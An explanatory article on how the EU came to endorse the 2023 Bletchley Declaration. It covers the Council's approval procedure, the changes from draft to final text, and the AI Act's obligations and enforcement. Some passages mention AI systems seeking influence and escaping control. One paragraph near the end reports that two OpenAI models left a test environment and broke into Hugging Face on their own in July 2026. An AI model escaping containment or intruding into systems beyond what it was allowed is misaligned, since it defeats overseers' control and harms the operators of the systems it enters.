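# The European Union's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

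## The summit, the declaration and the EU's place on the list

The European Union (EU) is a party in its own name to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that it and 28 countries agreed on 1 November 2023 at a summit in England. In the list at the end of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU appears between China and France and is the only entry that is not a country. Six of its 27 member states are also listed individually: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

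The British government under Rishi Sunak convened the summit, bringing about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park for two days of talks on "frontier AI". The declaration uses that term for two kinds of AI that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day: highly capable general-purpose models and some narrow systems that could cause harm. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of such AI.

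The British government had published five objectives for the summit on 4 September. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks and of the need for action, and a process for continuing international work. It also wanted to discuss what individual organisations should do about safety, where governments could do research together (on testing models, for instance), and how safe development would let AI do good around the world. The declaration, which the countries agreed to on the first day, mainly served the first two objectives. On the second day, countries backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and some of them agreed with the leading AI companies on government-led testing of new models before release. Parties that endorsed the declaration were not automatically included in the testing plan.

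The declaration is a political text. Its main verbs are "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", and it has no numbered articles, ratification procedure or means of enforcement. Council papers call it "the communiqué" and class it as a non-binding instrument, the EU's term for a text agreed with outside parties that creates no legal obligations.

### How a union of states can be a party

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It also represents the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy, so it attended the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees from the day before the summit, places the "European Commission" under multilateral organisations and the six member states under governments.

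The Council, made up of the governments of the 27 member states, sets the Union's policy towards other countries and decides what the Union will endorse; the Commission cannot decide this alone. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, prepares the Council's decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2023) covers 18 to 23 October, when Coreper discussed the tobacco convention, fluorinated gases and Baltic fishing quotas, prepared a round of talks on the EU's own AI law, and heard from the Commission about the G7's AI principles. It also handled non-binding instruments with Australia and the United States, on raw materials and on steel, so a text like the Bletchley Declaration was ordinary business for it, even if the subject was new.

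The European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, is a separate body with a similar name. It met on 26 and 27 October, less than a week before the summit. Its conclusions (European Council, 2023) cover Ukraine, the Middle East, the budget, the economy and migration, and do not mention artificial intelligence.

Under Article 1 of the Treaty on European Union, the member states "confer competences" on the Union, a competence being the legal power to act in a given field. Article 47 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2020) states that "The Union shall have legal personality." The EU can therefore enter into commitments in its own right. *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements* (Mańko, 2024) explains that Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides a further legal basis for binding agreements, and that the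 Parliament's part in them follows its law-making powers.

A political declaration requires less of its parties than a treaty does, so the EU could endorse the Bletchley Declaration without that treaty-making procedure. In practice, it needed the other governments to accept the EU on the list.

International bodies do not always accept the EU on the same terms. *A Seat at the Table* (Solacolu, 2026) describes the EU as having "full legal personality but not statehood" and sets out how its status varies: it is a full member of the World Trade Organization, an "enhanced observer" at the UN General Assembly and a de facto observer at the Arctic Council. It has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, although its own treaty requires it to. The rules of such bodies come from treaties that states wrote for states. The Bletchley summit had no founding treaty, so a single line at the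 foot of the declaration was enough to include the EU. That line extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their competences. Seven multilateral organisations were on the attendee list, among them the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe, but only the EU, through the Commission, appears in the declaration.

### Endorsing, signing and counting

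"The EU signed as a bloc" is a natural way to describe what happened, but the verb is wrong and the noun is loose.

The declaration has no signature block. Under the heading "Agreement", the text of 1 November 2023 gives 29 names after the words "The countries represented were". "Represented" must mean something closer to "in agreement" than "in attendance", because the list differs from that of the confirmed attendees. It omits New Zealand, which was among the confirmed attendees on 31 October, and includes Chile, which was not. Late changes of plan might explain those two differences, but they would hardly explain why all six multilateral organisations other than the EU are missing.

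New Zealand's later decision to join also suggests that the list records endorsement of the declaration, not just attendance at the summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in the web version that officials updated on 13 February 2025, has the same paragraphs and the same 29 names as the original. The only addition is a sentence on New Zealand, which "joined the commitment to the Bletchley Declaration" on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

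British officials used inconsistent verbs on the day. The UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) describes countries as "agreeing" in one paragraph and "endorsing" in the next, and later quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, referring to an agreement "signed by attendees from across the globe".

The EU consistently called its action an endorsement. The full title of the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023), dated 25 October, includes the intention "to endorse the communiqué" on behalf of the EU. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2023), the notice that all delegations had voted in favour, also uses the term "endorsement".

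Officials did write "sign" on other occasions. Before the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Council of the European Union (2024) recorded the Commission's request for "endorsement to sign on behalf of the EU" three separate texts. In that case the Council gave the endorsement and the Commission signed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the EU among the "signatories" of the Seoul ministerial statement. For the Paris summit of February 2025, the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) returned to "endorsement by the Commission, on behalf of the Union". Collins, New Zealand's technology minister, made a similar distinction in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, which describes the country as "joining" the Bletchley Declaration but having "signed" at Seoul.

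The declaration is non-binding, so its legal effect is the same whether the EU "signed" or "endorsed" it. "Endorsed" is more accurate because the published declaration has no EU official's signature on it.

The EU took part as a single party, and six of its member states also took part in their own right. The other 21 had a vote in the Council but were not listed separately. They approved the Commission's action on behalf of the Union but did not endorse the declaration as states. This difference matters somewhat because the EU does not hold every power that bears on AI, and governments guard their powers over national security in particular. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note from that November, the Council's presidency called it "imperative" to spell out an exception for national security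 in the EU's AI law.

The list has 28 countries, six of them EU members, and all 28 endorsed the declaration in their own right on 1 November. Adding all 27 EU members to the 22 listed countries outside the EU gives 49 states that either endorsed it themselves or belong to a union that did. New Zealand has since raised that total to 50. The British press release is inconsistent about whether the 28 include the EU. Its opening summary refers to "28 countries convened by the UK and including the US, EU and China", while its body refers to 28 countries "as well as the EU", which matches the list. Some of the press miscounts may have begun with the opening summary.

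### The EU on AI risk before the summit

On 13 September 2023, seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave the annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. In *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) briefly described what AI would do for health care, productivity and the climate, then warned against underestimating "the very real threats". She quoted a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published that May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. She credited it to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts. She clearly meant her audience to take it seriously, but she did not say in her own words that AI might cause human extinction, or how likely she thought it was. She then discussed how fast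 the technology was moving and its many civilian and military uses.

She grouped her proposals under guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the AI Act, then before the Parliament and the Council, which she called a blueprint for the whole world. Under governance, she wanted a counterpart to the IPCC, the UN panel that summarises climate science for governments. "I believe we need a similar body for AI", she said. It would involve scientists, technology companies and independent experts, and cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks. For innovation, she offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers, and she wanted companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily until the law took effect.

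The report that Bengio led after Bletchley went some way towards the idea of a global panel, though an expert report on frontier AI is a smaller undertaking. Von der Leyen's passage on AI does not mention the UK summit, whose objectives the British government had published nine days earlier. The international efforts she named were the voluntary commitments of seven American companies and the G7's Hiroshima Process.

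The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part, set up the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 to agree on guardrails for advanced AI. The Commission began working on a code of conduct for developers at the end of that month. On 20 October, the EU and the United States confirmed their "joint intention to endorse" such a code in the Council of the European Union's *U.S.-EU Summit Joint Statement* (2023). On 30 October, the day the Council's vote on Bletchley closed, G7 leaders agreed on the voluntary code and eleven guiding principles, and von der Leyen was among those who subscribed. The principles ask developers to reduce risks and misuse, report incidents, invest in cybersecurity and label AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) describes them as a complement to the binding rules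 of the AI Act.

When the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, it had just backed, in the G7, another voluntary text on much the same class of AI. The EU takes part there in its own name beside France, Germany and Italy, which makes the G7 an obvious precedent for the EU's place on the Bletchley list.

The AI Act was still unfinished, including its rules on frontier models. The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, the Council had settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The three institutions then began trilogues, the closed negotiations in which they work out a common text. At the fourth trilogue, on 24 October 2023, the negotiators agreed how to decide which AI systems count as high-risk. They also discussed foundation models and general-purpose AI but, according to the Council, reached no agreement on either. The next trilogue was on 6 December.

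The member states were also divided. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed stricter criteria and rules for "high-impact" foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, several governments, including France's and Germany's, wanted the law to address the risks of AI systems rather than the underlying models. All three countries are on the Bletchley list. Eight days before the EU endorsed the declaration, which singles out frontier models, its legislators had failed to agree on how to regulate them.

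## How the Commission was authorised to negotiate and endorse

### The rule on non-binding instruments

The EU treaties lay down no procedure for political texts like the Bletchley Declaration. The rule the Commission had to follow in October 2023 comes from *Council v Commission* (Case C-660/13), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled a dispute about Swiss money for Croatia on 28 July 2016.

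Switzerland has access to the EU's internal market and contributes money to the EU's newer members. In a 2006 memorandum it offered one billion Swiss francs for the ten countries that had joined in 2004, and a 2008 addendum covered Bulgaria and Romania. The Council's president and the Commission signed both texts for the EU. In December 2012, with Croatia about to join, the Council invited the Commission to hold "the necessary discussions" on a further payment. The Commission negotiated 45 million francs over five years and decided on 3 October 2013 to sign alone. The Council and the member states objected at two working-party meetings that month. Two commissioners signed anyway on 7 November, and in December the Council took the Commission to court.

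The Council and the Commission agreed that the addendum was non-binding and that the treaty procedure for binding agreements did not apply. The Commission also accepted that the Council decides the Union's policy. It relied on Article 17(1) of the Treaty on European Union, which gives the Commission the task of representing the Union abroad. It argued that if the Council has already taken a position, signing a non-binding text that reflects that position is only an act of representation and needs no further approval. In the Commission's view, the Council had taken its position on Croatia in 2012 and objected only to the procedure, not to the result of the talks.

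The Court rejected this in paragraphs 36 to 43. The Commission's power to represent the Union did not settle whether it needed approval before signing. The 2012 conclusions authorised talks but not a signature. Deciding to sign also requires assessing the Union's interests in its relations with the other country, "irrespective of whether or not that agreement is binding". That makes the decision policy-making, which Article 16(1) gives to the Council.

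The Commission's strongest argument was that the Council had already made this assessment when it asked for the talks. The Court answered that nobody can know at that stage what the talks will produce, so the Council must check and approve the final text, even if it matches the negotiating mandate exactly. The Court therefore annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new decision replaced it, to avoid harming relations with Switzerland.

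Ten member states had intervened in support of the Council, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which was then a member. Seven years later, the EU's endorsement at a summit hosted by the British government depended on the rule these states had supported in court.

The judgment is mainly about the signature at the end of talks. It is less explicit about whether the Council must also approve their opening, and that requirement rests in good part on how the Council's own lawyers read the ruling. They explained their reading to Coreper in the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016). Paragraph 42 of the judgment refers to the Council defining the Union's interest "in particular in the decision to open negotiations". The lawyers concluded from this that the Council must give its explicit authorisation twice, first before the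 talks, when it decides the counterparties and the subject, and again once there is a text.

The lawyers also held that the rule covers multilateral as well as bilateral texts, and texts that a single EU institution presents as its own. On that view, the Commission could not have bypassed the Council by endorsing the Bletchley Declaration as "the European Commission". The lawyers were interpreting a case that their side had won, so their reading calls for some caution. Still, the Commission has since worked with a two-step procedure and has explained its departures from it.

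The practical arrangements date from 2017. According to the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017), the Council's secretariat agreed on them with the Commission and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, and the three secretaries-general were to sign. The arrangements were meant to get information and texts to the Council "in a timely manner", so that it could use its powers. Council papers for the later AI summits cite them in a footnote, and the Austrian parliament's register of EU documents links them to the Bletchley file. The European Parliament has no vote at either step.

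### The Bletchley file, October 2023

The file went through the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, where officials from the member states prepare the Council's work on digital matters. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2023) for the working party's 12 October meeting lists items on the AI Act and the Council of Europe's planned AI convention, but none on the summit.

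The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2023), which the secretariat sent out on 11 October for a meeting on 17 October, lists the summit as the second of four items. The item is marked "NBI", for non-binding instrument, and "Information from the Commission". Officials in Brussels therefore knew three weeks before the summit that the EU would probably have a text to approve.

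The British government's draft of that text, which Bloomberg's reporters saw, is dated 16 October, one day before the meeting. On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. They also reported that the Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on the safety of frontier AI. It also wanted the summit's approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation, including attention to cyber-attacks and to advanced systems escaping control.

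The Commission was therefore pressing for particular content at least eight days before the Council began voting on whether to approve the negotiations. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023), also from 19 October, reported that the EU had not yet decided whether Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible for AI, would travel to Bletchley Park.

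The drafters seem to have met their deadline. Document 14673/23, dated 25 October, includes the words "Final version of the communiqué" in its title. Document 14528/23, a note for the ambassadors in Coreper, has the same date. The Austrian register's entry for that note, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the communiqué of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), links it to a working paper, WK 13285/23. This paper may have been the Commission's first written notice of its plans. The equivalent notice for the Paris summit a year later was also a working paper, and WK 13285/23 has a slightly lower number than another working paper from 23 October.

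Coreper dealt with the matter on Friday 27 October. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2023) lists the communiqué as item 36, in an annex of "non-discussion items" that the ambassadors approved together. On Bletchley, they decided that the Council should vote by written procedure, so ministers did not have to meet. At the same meeting, the Spanish presidency reported on the AI Act negotiations of 24 October.

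The secretariat opened the vote that day with the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023). In it, the secretariat asked the governments whether they authorised "the approval of the negotiations and the endorsement of the communiqué" on behalf of the EU. They had to answer yes or no by email before 17:00 Brussels time on Monday 30 October, which gave them a weekend and one working day. All delegations voted in favour. Governments could have attached statements, but the Council's notice closing the vote contains none.

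The summit opened on Wednesday 1 November. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2023) lists a debrief by the Commission at the working party's meeting on 9 November, a week after the summit ended. The next AI item is preparation for another round of talks on the AI Act.

### One vote on the talks and the text

The Council's vote met the central requirement of the Court's judgment because governments had the final text for five days and approved it before the Commission endorsed it. The Council's approval of the negotiations is stranger, because it came when the communiqué was already in its final version and there was apparently nothing left to negotiate. The Council's lawyers read the judgment as requiring that approval before the talks began.

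The Commission and the Council probably combined the two steps of authorising negotiation and authorising endorsement. This is an inference from the titles and from the question governments answered. Any reasons the Commission gave would probably be in document 14673/23, which the Council marked "LIMITE" to restrict its distribution. Separate steps were normal at the time. In the same week, Coreper cleared the opening of talks on global energy pledges and the signing of a finished memorandum with Greenland on raw materials.

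A separate first step would probably have achieved little for Bletchley. For both the Paris summit of 2025 and the New Delhi summit of 2026, thirteen days passed between the Commission's notice and the authorisation to negotiate. At that pace, a notice on 11 October 2023, when the secretariat put the summit on the working party's agenda, would have led to an authorisation on 24 October, one day before the wording was supposed to be final. The Council might have had time for a real first step if the Commission had asked in September, but the British draft did not reach its October form until the 16th. The whole Bletchley procedure, from the working party's meeting to the end of the vote, took thirteen days.

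The full title of Council of the European Union document 14673/23 refers to the Commission's intention "to coordinate the Member States' positions" as well as to endorse the communiqué. The Commission had reason to coordinate them because six member states were going to Bletchley in their own right, and each could have asked the British hosts for changes that the Commission did not want.

Other Council papers from that month use the word "coordination" in a way that fits this explanation. The working party's agenda for 12 October lists "coordination" ahead of a meeting on the Council of Europe convention, and Coreper's list has "EU Coordination" for a session of the UN's civil aviation agency. Member states have their own seats in both bodies. The title records only an intention to coordinate, not whether the Commission brought the six governments to a common line. The question in the written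 vote does not mention coordination.

### From the British draft to the final text

The passages that Bloomberg quoted from the draft of 16 October have close counterparts in the declaration. The negotiators toned most of them down.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October, in Milligan and Deutsch | Declaration of 1 November, from the UK government |
|---|---|---|
| How AI should be developed | "must be designed" | "should be designed" |
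| Size of the possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Where the harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and loss of control | "the most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| What loss of control means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
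| Which systems give developers a special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Measuring capabilities | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The declaration does not use the word "dangerous", but it keeps "catastrophic" from the draft, in a sentence that otherwise changed little. The largest change in substance is probably on control. The draft described AI systems that might try to gain influence and reduce human control, while the declaration has a more general phrase about alignment that attributes no aims to the systems.

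Neither the October press reports nor the Council's public papers show which changes the EU asked for, or whether it obtained any. Parts of the declaration would certainly have suited the Commission. One passage allows countries to classify risks according to "applicable legal frameworks", which leaves room for the AI Act's risk categories. The final line, on international organisations, was useful mainly to the EU. But Bloomberg quoted only parts of the draft, so both passages may have been in it from the start. Other governments also had reasons to want a text that did not constrain them.

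The evidence slightly suggests that the Commission did not weaken the passage about control. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the Commission wanted attention given to advanced systems escaping control, so it had no obvious motive for weakening the passage, though it might still have disliked the wording.

### The authorisations for later summits

For the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, the Commission openly combined the two steps. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) explains that this was because the organisers, South Korea and the United Kingdom, had told the Commission only "at a late stage" that they wanted participants to sign documents. A lack of time may also explain the single vote on Bletchley, given how quickly the British draft became a final text.

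Member states had a clearer chance to comment this time. The Commission showed the working party drafts of three texts on 8 May, invited written feedback and submitted revised versions on 13 May. The secretariat proposed that ministers approve them on 21 May, the first day of the summit, and allow the Commission to accept late changes that did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions". The question put to the vote on Bletchley included no such allowance, perhaps because the text was already final.

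For the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the EU followed the two steps in order. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission announced its intention to endorse a statement on 19 November 2024, and the Council authorised it to negotiate on 2 December, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. Delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Commission submitted a version reflecting their comments on 4 February. For Bletchley, the working party's agenda had a single information item, one day after the date on the British draft.

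The vote on the Paris statement was still rushed. The secretariat opened it on 5 February and extended it twice, and the Council of the European Union recorded that it ended on 6 February at 19:09, with every delegation in favour. Italy added a statement that it did not yet have enough details about a planned public-interest AI platform and so would decide later whether to join.

The Commission and the Council kept to two steps for the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The Commission's notice, the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), is dated 15 January. Coreper approved the authorisation to negotiate on 28 January, again without discussion, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf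 of the Union* (2026), dated 12 February, has "NBI procedure (2nd step)" in its title.

Coreper took that second step on 18 February, during the summit, which ran from 15 to 20 February. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026) for that week shows that the ambassadors approved the declaration and sent it to a written vote. Two days later, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced that Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen would endorse the declaration for the EU. The governments had presumably voted in favour by then, with even less time than they had for Bletchley, but they had agreed to the talks three weeks earlier.

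## What the text committed the EU to, and what it has done since

### The clauses by verb

By endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, the EU accepted certain beliefs about frontier AI and promised, in general terms, to keep working on it with other governments. The verbs in the UK government's published text show which clauses state beliefs and which make promises.

| Verb | Main content | What it asks of the EU |
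|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, "affirm", "recognise" | Frontier models have potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; understanding the risks is urgent; frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | To hold the view |
| "resolve" | Work together on safe AI; intensify cooperation on frontier risk; support a research network; sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research | To take part |
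| "our agenda … will focus on" | A shared scientific understanding of the risks; risk-based policies in each country | To have a policy and some expertise |
| "encourage" | Openness about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities | Little, since it mainly concerns developers |
| "welcome", "note" | Existing international efforts; common principles and codes of conduct | Nothing further |

The declaration says that frontier AI models could cause catastrophic harm, but it gives no probability, so a government could accept it and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. It does not define a catastrophe and, unlike von der Leyen in September, does not mention extinction. It says harm could arise from misuse or loss of control, partly because the models' capabilities are poorly understood and hard to predict. The parties are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology and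 the amplification of disinformation.

In the four resolutions, the parties promise activity, but they set no capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous, no deadline and no sanction. The only date they mention is 2024, the year in which they "look forward to meeting again". They use "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in the promise to "act" on frontier risk, and they twice allow approaches to depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

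The declaration is very hard to breach. A party could claim to have kept it whether it had a strict AI law or none. The EU would probably have breached it only by withdrawing from the summits and the scientific work. It would not have done so if the AI Act had collapsed in December 2023.

### What "countries" means for the EU and its members

The declaration's last line extends the word "countries" to international organisations "acting in accordance with their legislative or executive competences", which allows it to include the EU. It also extends "governments", a word that appears nowhere else in the declaration, so the line may be a stock formula or a leftover from an earlier draft. It does not extend "national", so "national circumstances" is an awkward fit for the EU, though "applicable legal frameworks" suits it much better.

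The line includes the EU but also limits what it promised. The Commission could commit the Union only to what the Union has the power to do. In 2023 the Union clearly had legislative power, since its institutions can pass laws for the internal market, but it had little executive power over AI models because it had no law on them to enforce.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and described the Commission as having "exclusive competence" over general-purpose AI models. The relevant line of the Bletchley Declaration has no cut-off date, so the EU's share of the undertakings has presumably grown with its powers.

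The six member states on the list accepted every clause for themselves, including in fields such as national security. They can also run their own research and testing bodies, as France does. But they no longer supervise developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, because that is the Commission's task.

The declaration does not commit the research budgets or security services of the 21 EU members that did not sign it individually, such as Poland, though companies there must follow the AI Act. France did sign, so it has formally made commitments that Poland has not, but the difference is hard to see in practice because no one can enforce the declaration against either government.

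### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The declaration's agenda includes "risk-based policies", with evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, more transparency from developers and expertise in the public sector. The EU adopted a binding law, though a published policy on frontier models and a few officials able to test them would arguably have been enough to meet this agenda.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, 38 days after the declaration. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, the first day of the Seoul summit. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for model developers began to apply a year later.

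The strictest of these duties cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
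- It can spread at scale through the products and services built on the models.

In a Q&A, the European Commission describes this more simply as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models of the time.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out which models belong in the category. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train the model. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language as the mark of any general-purpose model.

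This category only partly overlaps with Bletchley's "frontier AI". The frontier in the declaration moves with the best models, while the 10^25 threshold is fixed and covers more models as training runs grow, including some well behind the leaders. The Commission can change the threshold and is reviewing it. The declaration also includes some narrow AI systems, such as a tool that is dangerous in only one field, which fall outside a category for general-purpose models. The category also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release, although the parties at Bletchley affirmed that developers must consider safety "across the AI lifecycle".

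Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from developing the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
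- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attacks.

At Bletchley, the parties affirmed developers' responsibility to test their models and encouraged openness about dangerous capabilities. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act made testing and incident reporting legal obligations. The UK government recorded in its summary of the summit that "multiple participants" expected voluntary commitments to need a legal footing "in due course", and the EU's negotiators agreed on one within six weeks of the summit.

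### The code of practice

Article 55 is short and may leave developers unsure what an adequate risk assessment looks like. The Commission and its AI Office responded with a code of practice in July 2025. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a set of measures that developers can take to meet their obligations. On 18 July, about two weeks before the obligations began to apply, the Commission adopted separate guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover.

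The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for developers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. It is voluntary, but a company that does not join it must still comply with the law and, under Article 55, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so.

The risks that the Commission wants developers to address have much in common with those in the declaration. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), reporting on a Commission announcement, lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Cybersecurity and control are both in the declaration's passage on frontier AI. The declaration mentions human rights in an earlier paragraph on AI in daily life, while the Commission treats them as a concern for the most advanced models as well.

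The code has limited legal weight. The AI Act originally allowed the Commission to approve codes of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect. Legislators removed that power in the Digital Omnibus, explaining that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. The Commission must now publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and companies can rely on codes that it finds adequate.

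### The AI Office and its powers in late 2026

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, twelve weeks after Bletchley. The Office is part of the Commission, and any reference to it in the AI Act counts as a reference to the Commission. It gave the EU the "public sector capability" on the Bletchley agenda, but its tasks and timing suggest that the Commission created it mainly because of the AI Act, on which negotiators had reached a deal less than seven weeks before the decision.

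Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), officials can now request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a company to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines. Fines for breaching the model rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

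The Digital Omnibus had come into force six days earlier. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in sensitive areas of public life or in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone or amend the duties in Article 55 or the Commission's powers over models. It widened the AI Office's role by making it the sole supervisor of many AI systems built on a model from the same developer or another company in its group. For those systems, the Office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties.

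The Office used its powers over models within weeks, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and saw the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. An official had told Tech Policy Press, for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office still wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

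An incident in July 2026 had already raised doubts about the reporting system. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then. OpenAI did not necessarily break the law, since the intrusion may not have met the legal definition of a serious incident. But if Benifei was right, the official channel had failed to give the EU early warning of a loss of control, one of the two main dangers in the declaration.

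Staffing is another weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs. The Digital Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed.

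### The research network and the scientific report

The EU could honour the resolution to support a research network just by joining international scientific work and sending experts to it. It has at least joined. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU pledged to establish AI safety institutes and link them in a network, according to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025). The EU announced that the AI Office would take on the role, rather than creating a new institute.

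The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a Commission news item republished by the European Office of Cyprus, lists the Commission and bodies from nine countries as participants. France was the only EU member state among the nine. The members chose four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance on interpreting test results, and wider participation. Their plans included joint testing exercises.

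The AI Office is an unusual member because it is also a regulator. Torchio describes the institutes as advising governments, doing research and evaluating models, but not strictly able to regulate. The AI Office shares testing methods with them and can also fine the companies whose models it tests. Companies may therefore be more guarded with it than with an institute that depends on their cooperation, though they are also less free to refuse.

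The EU has played a smaller part in the scientific report. The declaration does not mention Bengio's report. The British government commissioned it and, according to its summary of the summit, planned an advisory panel with representatives of the participating countries. Bengio presented an interim version at the Seoul summit, and the final *International AI Safety Report* appeared before the Paris summit of February 2025. The EU supported the report, but the findings have no legal force in the EU. The AI Act's scientific panel has a more direct legal effect, since its alerts can lead the Commission to classify a model as posing a systemic risk.

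### Thresholds at Seoul and investment in Paris

The EU has kept its promise to sustain a global dialogue by joining the statements at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The content of those statements matters more than the EU's support for them in judging whether it also kept up the cooperation on frontier risk.

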